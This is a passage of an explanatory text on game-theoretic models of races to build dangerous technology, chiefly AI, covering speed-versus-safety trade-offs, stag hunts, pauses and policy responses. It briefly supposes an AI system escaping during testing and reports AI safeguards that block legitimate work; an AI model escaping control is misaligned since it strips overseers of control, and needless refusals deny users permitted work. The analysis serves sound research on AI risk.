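Up to this point, contestants could choose only how hard to compete, or whether to compete at all. Often they can also choose how careful to be. In the 1940s, some of the physicists working on the first atomic bomb worried that it might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, recounts that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, was prepared to stop if the chance of this was more than about three in a million. The calculated chance came out slightly lower, and the project continued. Polborn doubts that anyone could have known the risk so exactly. (An early hydrogen bomb turned out to be two and a half times as powerful as its designers had calculated.)

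A long pause for more calculations might have let Germany get the atomic bomb first. If the atmosphere had caught fire, nearly all of the victims would have been people with no say in the decision. Contestants can therefore be expected to take too little care, because care lowers their chance of winning and much of the harm from carelessness falls on others.

### A model of speed and accidents

A small made-up model contains both causes. Two contestants each choose a speed s between 0 and 1, where a lower speed means more care. Contestant 1 wins with probability s₁/(z + s₁ + s₂). This is the lottery rule with a constant z added to allow for the possibility that nobody wins. If contestant 1 wins, an accident happens with probability s₁. A safe win is worth V. If there is an accident, the winner gets no prize, each contestant loses D and bystanders lose B. Speed itself takes no effort or money,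 so the only reason to slow down is the risk of an accident.

Contestant 1 therefore expects

U₁ = [s₁(1 − s₁)V − (s₁² + s₂²)D] / (z + s₁ + s₂)

Setting the derivative with respect to s₁ to zero gives the first-order condition:

V − 2(V + D)s₁ = U₁

The left side is what a little more speed adds to the top of the fraction. It starts at V and shrinks as speed rises, because a faster contestant is more likely to turn its own win into an accident. The right side is there because more speed also increases the bottom of the fraction, which makes every existing prospect a little less likely. If both contestants choose the same speed s, the condition becomes

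[V − 2(V + D)s]·(z + 2s) = s(1 − s)V − 2s²D

With V = 1, D = 1 and z = 0.5, this simplifies to 5s² + s − 0.5 = 0, so each contestant chooses a speed of 0.232.

Now suppose that the two contestants could agree on a speed that maximised their combined payoff. For any given total speed, equal speeds cause the fewest accidents, so both would choose the same s. The first-order condition is

Vz = 2(V + 2D)·s(z + s)

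which gives a speed of 0.132. Somebody who also cared about bystanders would add their harm to the cost of an accident:

Vz = 2(V + 2D + B)·s(z + s)

With B = 8, the best speed for society is 0.042.

| | Speed | Chance that someone wins | Chance of an accident | Expected payoff of each contestant | Total, including bystanders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0.232 | 48% | 11.1% | 0.073 | −0.745 |
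| Best for the two contestants | 0.132 | 35% | 4.6% | 0.104 | −0.156 |
| Best for society | 0.042 | 14% | 0.6% | 0.063 | 0.077 |

Both contestants would gain if they both slowed down to 0.132, but neither would stick to it. If one did, the other's best reply would be to speed up to 0.219. The faster contestant's payoff would rise from 0.104 to 0.124, and the slower one's would fall to 0.058.

As before, B, the harm an accident does to bystanders, doesn't appear in the equilibrium condition. If B were 800 instead of 8, the best speed for society would be almost zero, but the contestants would still choose 0.232. The shared harm D does slow them down, unlike the shared harm in the earlier contests, because a contestant's speed now affects whether the harm happens as well as who wins. If D were zero, each would choose 0.408.

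### Separating the two causes

Setting both D and B to zero isolates the effect of competition, because an accident then wastes the prize but hurts nobody. Two contestants acting together would choose a speed of 0.309, but in equilibrium each chooses 0.408. They take too little care because some of what each gains by going faster is taken from the other.

Restoring D and B and removing one contestant shows the effect of bystander harm alone. The remaining contestant has nobody to race but still chooses a speed of 0.207, while the best speed for society is 0.048. So removing the competition would leave most of the problem in place in this example, where bystanders bear most of the harm.

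With two contestants, both causes operate at once. If one contestant raises its speed by 0.01 from the equilibrium, its own payoff hardly changes. Its rival loses about 0.0019 from a smaller chance of winning safely and 0.0037 from a greater risk of suffering an accident. Bystanders lose 0.029. The split among these losses depends heavily on the numbers chosen. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) measures the two causes in a more detailed model of AI developers.

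Company accounts tend to leave out the same people as the equilibrium condition. When the AI developer Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Chakravorti (2026) complained in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that the filing contained little about the risks to everyone else. However, such filings are meant to tell investors what could happen to their money.

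The model also leaves out any benefit to outsiders. A new drug or a better AI system may be worth far more to its users than to the company that sells it, and companies ignore this benefit as well as the harm. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, show when the two cancel out for a single firm. The firm releases its product at the right time for society if the ratio of the harm it doesn't pay for to the harm it does pay for equals the ratio of consumers' benefit to the firm's profit.

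The same rule applies when the two contestants act together. They bear a combined harm of 2 and bystanders bear 8, so the contestants' joint optimum, a speed of 0.132, is also society's optimum only if a safe win is worth 4 to bystanders. If it were worth about 20, the equilibrium speed of 0.232 would be optimal for society, and if it were worth more, the race would be too slow. Whether contestants take too little care therefore depends on what bystanders could gain as well as what they could lose.

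### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) is the best-known early model of this kind. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise.

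A team gets 1 if it builds a safe AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team builds a safe AI, where e is the teams' enmity. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. In the terms used for other contests, e is the effective prize. µ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. When µ is large, a less capable team usually can't overtake a more capable one by cutting corners.

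Armstrong and colleagues then ask what happens when the teams know more or less about each other.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, they all choose the same safety level. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth e, but only if the AI is safe, so the gain is εse/µ. The cost is ε/n, since the extra risk matters only if the team wins, which happens one time in n. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

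s = µ/(en)

or full safety if this is more than 1. More teams make each team less careful because each is less likely to be the one whose carelessness matters.

If each team knows only its own capability, a team with capability x chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams take the most risk because they would rarely win anyway, so the added danger seldom makes them worse off.

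If every team knows every other team's capability, only the gap Δ between the best two matters. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up would have to reduce its own safety to just below s − Δ, which would also be its expected payoff. It gets (1 − e)s if it lets the leader win. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most Δ/e without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. If the two are almost equally capable, the leader takes almost no precautions.

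The table shows the average chance of disaster that follows from these formulas.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Importance of capability (µ) | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Disaster is always least likely when the teams know nothing. In the first row, two bitter enemies who know nothing take every precaution, but once they know who is ahead, the chance of disaster is 42 percent. When enmity and µ are both low, as in the last row, telling every team everything can be safer than letting each team know only about itself.

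Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it can lower it when each team knows only its own capability. With e = 0.5 and µ = 4, the risk falls from 4.7 percent with two teams to 4.0 percent with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

The finding about information depends on the highest score always winning. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add luck, so that a small lead only slightly raises the chance of winning. Contestants who learn they are far apart then compete less, while those who learn they are close cut corners. The paper finds that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only if a small lead is nearly decisive, and that public knowledge is often safer when luck matters more.

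This matters in practice because governments that want to regulate AI usually start by asking developers to disclose more. The 2013 result would be a poor reason not to ask, because real races involve a lot of luck and the model does not include agreements, which are hard to reach if nobody knows what the others are doing.

### Dividing resources between speed and safety

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, safety lowers a team's score but costs no money. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead models firms with limited resources racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which makes it more likely to reach AGI first, and safety, which makes "doom" less likely but slows the firm down. Doom harms every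 firm, whichever one causes it.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes into speed. AGI then arrives sooner, and its arrival is more likely to end in doom.

An adapted version of the speed model shows why. (This is a simplified illustration, and the numbers aren't theirs.) Suppose the industry has two units of resources, divided equally among the firms, and let s be the share of its resources that a firm puts into speed. A firm's chance of winning is proportional to the resources it puts into speed, and s is still its chance of an accident if it wins. With two firms, this is the same model as before.

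| Firms | Share of resources put into speed | Expected payoff of each firm | Expected payoff of a firm that stops while the others continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.3% | 0.268 | 0 |
| 2 | 23.2% | 0.073 | −0.073 |
| 3 | 25.0% | 0 | −0.100 |
| 4 | 25.9% | −0.038 | −0.114 |
| 5 | 26.5% | −0.061 | −0.122 |
| 10 | 27.7% | −0.107 | −0.138 |

When a firm speeds up, it raises its chance of winning partly by lowering its rivals' chances. The smaller the firm, the more it gains by speeding up, relative to the chance it already has. A firm that holds a tenth of the industry's resources can take from nine rivals of its own size, while a firm that holds half can take from only one.

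### Racing for something not worth having

The payoffs in the table become negative above three firms. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a similar cutoff in their own model and call it a critical market size. Firms expect to gain from the arrival of AGI in markets below this size, but they still race in larger markets, where they expect to lose.

With five firms in the example, each expects to lose 0.061. All five would prefer that nobody built the technology, which would leave each with zero. But a firm that quits alone can still be harmed by an accident, and it expects to lose 0.122. As Dziuda says in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

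This may explain why the heads of some AI companies warn about the dangers of AI while spending billions of dollars on building it. Their warnings could be sincere, though this doesn't show that they are. It also gives them a reason to ask for regulation, because a rule that binds every firm lets each one be more careful without falling behind. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which models when firms stop, recounts that in January 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if every competitor joined in.

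According to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the chance that it ends in doom rises on one side of the same cutoff and falls on the other.

This happens in the speed model too. When each firm's resources double, the share it puts into speed falls from 23.2 to 22.4 percent if there are two firms, but rises from 26.5 to 27.2 percent if there are five. With two firms, each wants the technology to exist and hurries partly because otherwise nobody might succeed. More resources mean that somebody probably will, so each has less reason to hurry. With five firms, each would rather that nobody succeeded, which holds it back slightly. When resources grow, the technology is likely to arrive whatever one firm does, so each has less reason to hold back.

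For two firms, each success is a bit safer, but the chance of a success rises from 48 to 64 percent, so the overall chance of an accident rises from 11.1 to 14.3 percent. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much good a safe success does.

### What a government could do about it

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that several policies can each help in some circumstances. One is to have fewer firms. Another is to regulate resources such as computing power, but this can backfire when there are only a few firms, because they might have spent some of those resources on safety. Dziuda suggests combining the two by limiting the number of competitors, then supporting those that remain so that they have the resources for both safety and progress.

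In the speed model, merging five firms into two reduces the risk attached to a success from 26.5 to 23.2 percent. Even a single firm with all the industry's resources would take a risk of 18.3 percent, above the 4.6 percent that would be best for society when the harm to bystanders is 8. Mergers weaken the competition for the prize but give firms no reason to care about bystanders. They can also raise prices for customers.

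A firm can also help by credibly committing to more caution. The article from UChicago Harris explains that its rivals should then slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. In the speed model with two firms, the committing firm gains very little. If it commits to a speed of 0.21, its rival slows from 0.232 to 0.229. The committing firm's payoff rises from 0.0734 to 0.0740, and its rival's rises to 0.0852. A firm might well decide that this isn't worth the trouble, particularly if it had to pay outside inspectors to make the promise believable.

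The last proposal is for the government to enter the race with a cautious project. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that this can help by offering a safer route to AGI and by encouraging private firms to be more careful. This is surprising because adding another firm normally makes the race more dangerous. The benefit depends on the public project staying cautious, and a government that thought it was racing another country might not keep it cautious.

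### When more rivals mean more care

An earlier model by Polborn, one of the three economists, gives the opposite answer about the number of competitors. Each contestant decides how powerful to let its technology become. If any contestant's technology exceeds some unknown level of power, everyone dies. Otherwise, each contestant's chance of winning depends on how powerful its technology is compared with the others'.

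In any equilibrium where no contestant randomizes, all contestants choose the same level of power, even if some want to win much more than others. Anyone below the highest level could become more powerful without adding to the danger, so they would have no reason to hold back. The contestant who values winning most limits how safe everyone can be, because at any safer level it would choose more power. Everyone being as reckless as possible is always an equilibrium.

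Suppose that a catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good, and that the chance of winning is proportional to power. Polborn's formula then implies that two contestants will each keep increasing their power at least until a further 1 percent increase would reduce everyone's chance of survival by 0.1 percent. With ten contestants, the figure is 0.043 percent, so they can stop earlier. The figure is highest with two contestants, which makes two the worst number.

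The models give different results because they differ on whose carelessness is dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. A team with nine equal rivals has a one in ten chance of winning, so its recklessness usually does no damage. In Polborn's model, the most reckless contestant endangers everyone whether or not it wins. Extra rivals reduce what it can gain by being even more reckless, but not what it can lose.

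Which model fits AI better probably depends on the type of accident. A system that escapes during testing is dangerous even if its developer is in last place. If the danger comes from putting a system in charge of something important, the leader's choices matter most, because few people will give that role to the third-best system. So the case for having fewer developers is weaker than the 2026 model alone suggests, though neither model shows that competition between two firms is safer than having just one.

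### Does safety slow developers down?

All these models assume that care makes a contestant less likely to win. One can object that dangerous technology often doesn't work very well. In *AI arms race*, a LessWrong forum discussion of Armstrong and colleagues' paper, one reader argued that teams would have to be safe in at least some respects for their AI to be effective in the real world.

Rushing surely makes a product worse and so less likely to win, but this slows contestants less than one might expect. Suppose that in the speed model with two contestants, it changes a contestant's weight in the contest from s to s(1 − s), where s is its speed. The weight is then greatest at a speed of 0.5, and a contestant who takes no care at all (s = 1) never wins. Each contestant now chooses a speed of 0.198 instead of 0.232, which is still above the best speed for the two of them, 0.125, and the best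 for society, 0.041.

Contestants take precautions that help them win on their own initiative, but they neglect further precautions that would make the world safer without helping them win. The models need only assume that contestants stop at the point where more care would leave them worse off, which is weaker than assuming that all care does.

Firms also have more reason to take precautions that protect their own customers, because they lose business mainly by harming those customers, as the British financial penalties suggested. A developer is likely to gain customers by making its AI more reliable, but stopping the AI from helping hackers mostly protects people who aren't customers and may annoy some who are.

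In September 2026, OpenAI warned that the safeguards on a new model might mistake legitimate work for misuse and slow or stop it, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Anthropic, meanwhile, advertised that its new models would interrupt users less, with 85 percent fewer interventions on medical and biology questions. Evidently both companies thought that customers disliked the safeguards. But a safeguard that gets better at telling a hacker from a security engineer can interrupt fewer customers and still stop as many attacks, so research can make taking care less of a disadvantage.

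Safety research also needs computing power, which a developer could otherwise use to train stronger models or serve customers. The amounts may be small, though. Gan assumes that developers put half of their computing power into research on stronger models and 5 percent into safety, and that they then need 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under the paper's formula, moving all the safety computing power into research on stronger models would save only about half a month, while halving the computing power for that research would add about four months.

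If these assumptions are roughly right, a developer can do quite a lot of safety research and hardly fall behind, but it loses the lead if it slows down. These are guesses about a technology that doesn't exist yet, and half a month could still decide a very close race.

A reputation for safety can help a developer in other ways, for example by attracting staff. The State of AI, a commentary site, argues that talking about danger has been good marketing for Anthropic, and mentions an employee who joined because of the company's reputation. The employee said that safety work there was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving. Anthropic itself doesn't seem to think that caution will put it ahead of its rivals. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's close reading of the company's filing, concludes that Anthropic won't slow down unless the rest of the industry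 does, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't get AI to improve itself.

Waiting can also be an advantage. In Choi and colleagues' model, two firms with similar technology each decide whether to release it now or test it first. The firm that releases first gets a larger share of the market, so both may release too early. But if the technology turns out unsafe, the firm that waited learns this from its rival's release, and the rival bears the loss. When tests are unreliable and the two technologies are very similar, each firm may prefer to let the other go first. Then too few firms release early, even though both would earn more on average if both did.

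Choi and colleagues find that as the technology becomes more likely to be unsafe, firms go from releasing it too early to waiting too long. When the danger is great enough, no firm releases early, and competition no longer makes a difference. Their model assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product after one period and do no further harm. A firm has much less to gain by waiting for a rival to make the first mistake if that mistake could kill everyone.

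## Whether fear of a shared catastrophe stops the race

People sometimes argue that nobody would race towards a disaster that would also destroy the winner. The argument has three premises:

- Winning would cost the winner more than the prize is worth.
- The contestants know this.
- A contestant who doesn't race avoids the loss.

The last premise usually fails because, as in the earlier models, a contestant that drops out still suffers the harm if a rival continues and wins. Each contestant therefore has to compare racing with being the only one to stop.

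### When nobody has to win

In the basic lottery contest, a harm shared by every contestant had no effect on effort, because somebody was certain to win and cause it. Now add the constant z, so that a contestant wins with probability x/(z + X) and it is possible that nobody wins. Any win costs both contestants D, and there is no harm if nobody wins. Each contestant then expects

(V·x − D·X)/(z + X) − x

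An extra unit of effort now makes the disaster more likely as well as improving the contestant's own chance. With two contestants, and y for the rival's effort, the first-order condition is

[(V − D)·z + V·y]/(z + X)² = 1

Take V = 100 and z = 10 as a made-up example. If the rival spends nothing, a contestant's first unit of effort brings in (100 − D)/10 and costs one, so starting a race pays only if D is below 90. If both contestants spend the same amount x, the condition becomes

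4x² − 60x + 10D − 900 = 0

This has a positive solution as long as D is at most 112.5. So when D is below 90, the only symmetric equilibrium is a race. From 90 to 112.5, racing and restraint are both equilibria, and above 112.5 only restraint is.

| Shared harm (D) | Effort of each in a race | Chance that somebody wins | Payoff from racing | Payoff from stopping alone | Is restraint an equilibrium? |
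|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.3 | 83% | 17.2 | 0 | No |
| 50 | 20 | 80% | −20 | −33.3 | No |
| 100 | 13.1 | 72% | −49.3 | −56.7 | Yes |
| 110 | 10 | 67% | −50 | −55 | Yes |
| 120 | No race | – | – | – | Yes |

When the harm is 100, two contestants who race each expect a payoff of −49, although both would get 0 if neither raced. If one stops while the other keeps its effort at 13.1, the chance of disaster falls only from 72 to 57 percent. The one who stops avoids about 16 in expected harm and saves 13 in effort, but gives up a 36 percent chance of winning 100. Stopping therefore saves about 29 but gives up an expected 36, so both keep racing.

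If the harm is 110, even the winner ends up with 100 − 110 − 10 = −20, which is worse than if the race had never happened. Racing is still the best reply to a rival who races.

Which equilibrium the contestants reach depends on how much effort each expects the other to spend. At a harm of 100, the tipping point is an effort of about 1.9. Both spending exactly that amount is also an equilibrium, but a fragile one. A contestant who expects its rival to spend less than 1.9 does best to spend even less, and both end up stopping. A contestant who expects its rival to spend slightly more than 1.9 does best to outspend it, and both efforts rise to 13.1.

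A race between two contestants can continue despite any harm up to V/2 + V²/(16z), if z is less than a quarter of V. If z is 1 instead of 10, so that somebody will almost certainly win, this limit rises from 112.5 to 675. Adding contestants also raises the limit, because a contestant who stops alone leaves more rivals still racing. With five contestants and z = 10, the limit is 180, but the harm at which restraint becomes possible is still 90.

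As before, harm to bystanders isn't in the contestants' payoffs, so it moves none of these limits.

In this contest, neither contestant sees the other's choice before making its own. At a harm of 100, a contestant who saw its rival stop for good would stop too, because it would gain nothing by winning alone. At a harm of 50, it would carry on and spend 12.4.

### Prisoner's dilemma or coordination problem?

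In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both do better if neither defects than if both do. In a stag hunt, each player prefers to cooperate if the other will, and to defect if the other won't. People who write about AI disagree about which game the AI race resembles. This matters because players who trust each other to cooperate will do so in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma they still do better by defecting unless the payoffs change.

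When the shared harm in the contest above is between about 22.5 and 90, the contest resembles a prisoner's dilemma. Both contestants would be better off without a race, but each would start one if the other held back. When the harm is from 90 to 112.5, the contest is a stag hunt.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is so dangerous that it is a "trust dilemma", or stag hunt. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, makes the same case with a simple model. Two sides each decide whether to build superintelligence. If both build it, each has an even chance of finishing first. The winner either controls its AI and takes something from the loser, or loses control of it, which dooms both sides.

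Say that winning is worth 10, losing costs 10 and doom costs 90. The type of game depends on the chance that the winner loses control:

| | 5% chance of doom | 20% chance of doom |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side builds | 0 | 0 |
| Building alone | 5 | −10 |
| Both sides build | −4.5 | −18 |
| Holding back while the other side builds | −14 | −26 |

If the chance of doom is 5 percent, each side does better by building, whatever the other side does. At 20 percent, a side that expects the other to hold back would rather hold back too. This preference changes at 10 percent, which is the value of winning divided by the sum of that value and the loss from doom, or 10/(10 + 90).

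The essay is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who wrote online that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, but that building AGI and using it are the same act. If so, a country that held back would have nothing to retaliate with. Ash concluded that deterrence works only if the chance of doom is well above 50 percent. By the essay's formula, that figure is right only for someone who thinks winning is as good as doom is bad. A reader pointed out that some people may come close to this, because the head of an AI company might expect to live more or less forever with superintelligence and to die of old age without it.

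The essay also quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote in 2024 that a treaty would be very unstable because a country a few months behind might stay behind permanently. In the essay's model, the penalty for losing doesn't determine whether the game is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, but it does affect how much the two sides must trust each other to hold back. At a 20 percent chance of doom and a penalty of 10, a side should hold back if it is at least 44 percent sure that the other will. With a penalty of 50, it must be at least 71 percent sure. So Aschenbrenner's worry is still a reason to expect a race, even if the game is a stag hunt.

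Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that anything that solves a prisoner's dilemma also solves a stag hunt. Mistaking a prisoner's dilemma for a stag hunt is therefore riskier than the reverse. Inspectors and penalties would work in either game, but reassurance alone would fail if the race is a prisoner's dilemma.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) finds both types, although its title suggests only one. It models two countries that each choose between a normal approach and a faster, riskier one. When the advantage of being first outweighs the perceived risks of going faster, both are likely to speed up. When the risks outweigh the advantage, they may still speed up, but cooperation becomes more stable. The paper assumes that one of the countries will certainly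 build AGI, so cooperation can make it safer but can't prevent it.

### A pause out of self-interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) shows when a moratorium on superintelligence would be consistent with each country's own interests, contrary to a common objection. In its model, two countries each choose to race or to pause. A country that races is faster, but if it wins, it has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its AI, a figure based on surveys of experts. A country that pauses is slower but has no risk of losing control of its own AI. If either country loses control, both suffer a loss of C, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1.

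If the countries are equally capable, the winner takes everything and luck plays only a small part, a country that races while the other pauses wins 82 percent of the time. In that case, according to the paper's formulas, a joint pause is stable if C is above 1.6 and a joint race is stable if C is below 8.9. Between these values, both are stable, as in the lottery contest.

If the winner's advantage shrinks by 30 percent, the limits fall to 0.8 and 5.9. If luck matters twice as much, they fall to 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners then gives a country less of an advantage. Roussel and colleagues describe this second change as greater uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but it measures luck, because somebody always wins in their formulas.

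A large lead can make a pause easier to reach, since the leader will pause without needing to trust anyone. Suppose the leader would beat the other country 88 percent of the time if both took the same care. If C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the weaker country races because it sees a chance to catch up. The leader still wins 62 percent of the time. If C is above 3.6, the only stable outcome is that both pause.

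The model makes pausing look more attractive than a real moratorium might be, because even when both countries pause, one of them still gets superintelligence safely and enjoys the benefits. The proposal that Roussel and colleagues discuss, a 2025 statement organised by the Future of Life Institute, would prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. Suppose these conditions were never met, so that a pause gave both countries nothing, and that a country that broke the pause would be sure to win. With the same 15 percent risk, breaking the pause would then be worth 0.85 − 0.15C, and equally matched countries would keep pausing only if C were above 5.7 instead of 1.6.

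Roussel and colleagues think governments are coming to see C as larger. They point to open letters, opinion polls, the international declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in 2023 and the safety institutes that several countries have set up since. These show that concern has grown, but they don't show how governments weigh a catastrophe against winning, and the model depends on that.

### The "suicide region"

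Others argue that the size of the catastrophe makes no difference once a race is under way. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two countries that could each deploy AGI. Deploying costs I. With probability π the AI is safe and the country that deployed it gets V, while the other country gets nothing. (Tan also considers cases where the loser gets a share.) Otherwise, both lose D. The payoffs are

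- π·V − (1 − π)·D − I for the country that deploys first
- −(1 − π)·D for the other country

The expected harm, (1 − π)·D, is the same in both cases, so it doesn't affect which one a country prefers. Deploying first is better as long as V is above I/π, however large D is. But its expected payoff is positive only if V is above [I + (1 − π)·D]/π. Tan calls the range between these values the suicide region, because in it a country deploys first even though it expects a loss.

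Suppose I = 8, π = 0.8 and D = 100. A country prefers to be first if V is above 10, but expects to gain only if V is above 35. If V is 20, deploying first has an expected payoff of −12, and letting the rival deploy first has an expected payoff of −20. If D rises to 1,000, the suicide region grows from 10–35 to 10–260. A greater danger widens the region because it raises the value above which a country expects to gain, but doesn't change the value above which it prefers to be first.

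Tan contrasts this with the nuclear standoff, in which a country that didn't attack could expect to survive. The prospect of a more destructive war therefore deterred attack, because it made attacking less attractive without changing the payoff from waiting.

But the comparison leaves out the case where neither country deploys. With V = 20, a country confident that its rival would hold off would do better to hold off too, getting 0 instead of −12. On these payoffs, then, the suicide region is a stag hunt. The prisoner's dilemma arises at higher values of V. If V is 50, deploying alone has a payoff of 12, although the two countries together lose 8. Tan replies to Abraham and colleagues that their model describes the choice before a race begins, while in a race already under way each country assumes the other will press on. If so, the size of the catastrophe has no effect, because neither country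 believes its own restraint will lead the other to hold back.

Believing that one's own side is safer makes things worse, as it did in the lottery contest between contestants with a conscience. If a country puts its own chance of building a safe AI at 80 percent and its rival's at 75 percent, deploying first seems to prevent an expected harm of 5. The country will then deploy once V exceeds 3.75 instead of 10, and it will deploy sooner the more it fears a catastrophe.

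This is why Tan expects "warning shots", smaller disasters that might frighten everyone into caution, to do little by themselves. If an accident only convinces both countries that a catastrophe would be worse than they thought, D rises but the comparison between going first and going second doesn't change. If each country thinks it is the more careful one, the accident may speed them up. An accident would help if it led governments to change the payoffs, for example by making the country that deploys pay for the harm. Tan calculates that a liability of 2D, the two countries' combined loss, would make them wait until deployment was worthwhile for both together. In the example, the liability would be 200, and the countries would wait until V reached 60.

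Under Tan's formula, warning shots could have more effect than this suggests. An accident might also convince countries that their AI is less likely to be safe. If that lowers π from 0.8 to 0.4, V has to reach 20 instead of 10 before a country wants to be first. In a race that nobody has to win, a higher D can be enough to stop the race. In the lottery contest, raising both contestants' estimate of the harm from 80 to 100 makes restraint possible, and raising it to 120 ends the race.

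### When rivals can see each other stop

Unlike in the models so far, a contestant that stops in Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* can count on its rival to notice and respond. Two firms each improve a technology until they decide to stop, and stopping is permanent. When a firm's technology improves, it earns more profit, some of it taken from its rival. While either firm is still developing, a disaster could end both firms' profits forever, and the risk depends on how advanced the leading firm's technology is.

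A firm keeps developing the technology while the percentage growth in its profits from further progress is greater than the risk of disaster. If each firm can immediately see when the other stops, the technology always ends up between two limits. The lower limit is where a firm would stop if its rival had never started. The upper limit is where a firm would stop if it believed its rival was about to freeze at its current level. Neither firm goes beyond the upper limit, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and have no reason to continue.

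In one of the paper's examples, a firm's progress raises the value of its market by 30 percent a year, taking the model's unit of time as a year, and being ahead also wins it a bigger share. The risk of disaster starts at 20 percent a year and grows by 40 percent a year (all of these are continuous rates). Working through the formulas gives these results:

| Where development stops | Years of development | Chance of disaster |
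|---|---|---|
| Best for the two firms together | 1.0 | 22% |
| Lower limit under competition | 1.9 | 44% |
| Upper limit under competition | 3.5 | 78% |

Perfect observation stops the firms from racing forever, but each still tries to take market share from the other until the risk becomes very high.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that when one firm stops, its rival finds out only after a random delay. If the delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race forever and disaster is certain, though there are also equilibria in which both stop. In their numerical example, disaster strikes after about a year of racing on average, and the delay would have to average more than 15 years for racing forever to be an equilibrium. With shorter delays, both firms eventually stop, but each would like the other to stop first, so they go somewhat too far.

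Distrust does more damage. Suppose each firm thinks that its rival may be "crazy", meaning that it will never stop whatever happens. In the same example with an average delay of two years:

- If the chance that the rival is rational is below about 9 percent, every equilibrium ends in disaster.
- Between 9 and 17 percent, stopping immediately and racing to disaster are both equilibria for rational firms.
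- Above 17 percent, two rational firms probably stop. If the chance is 50 percent, they race forever no more than 4 percent of the time.

The firms need so little trust in this example because racing would almost certainly end in disaster. If the yearly rate of disaster were 0.6 instead of 1, then by the formulas each firm would need to see at least a 38 percent chance that its rival is rational.

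Faster news can also make matters worse. If a firm thinks there is an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational, stopping immediately is an equilibrium when news takes more than about 28 months on average. When it takes between 7 and 28 months, both firms always race to disaster. Below 7 months, stopping becomes possible again. With moderately fast news, each firm is tempted to keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped, and if both wait, neither gets it. When news is very fast, a firm can risk stopping first, because a rational rival will soon follow.

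The model assumes that the danger ends when development does. If the technology stays dangerous after firms stop developing it, a firm considers only the extra risk from further progress. A firm that already faces a high yearly risk has little future to protect, or "nothing left to lose" as Fudenberg and Koh put it, so it may go further than it would have if the risk had been lower.

### Slowing down instead of stopping

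In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI developers to slow down enough for safety research to catch up, and the heads of several rival companies soon agreed. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask whether firms that care only about profit could slow down like this without a government making them.

Each firm can now change its speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily but more slowly than a firm can go at full speed. There is no danger while the leading firm stays within what safety research can handle, and beyond that point the danger grows with the gap, or at least doesn't shrink. The firms can race at full speed, or they can pace themselves by advancing together at the speed of safety research.

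Let g be the speed of safety research as a share of full speed, α the rate at which a firm's progress raises its own profit, and β the rate at which it lowers its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing as a single number, the constant risk that would make racing exactly as attractive as it really is. There are three cases:

- If this risk is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting pacing isn't.
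- If it is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both are equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing isn't.

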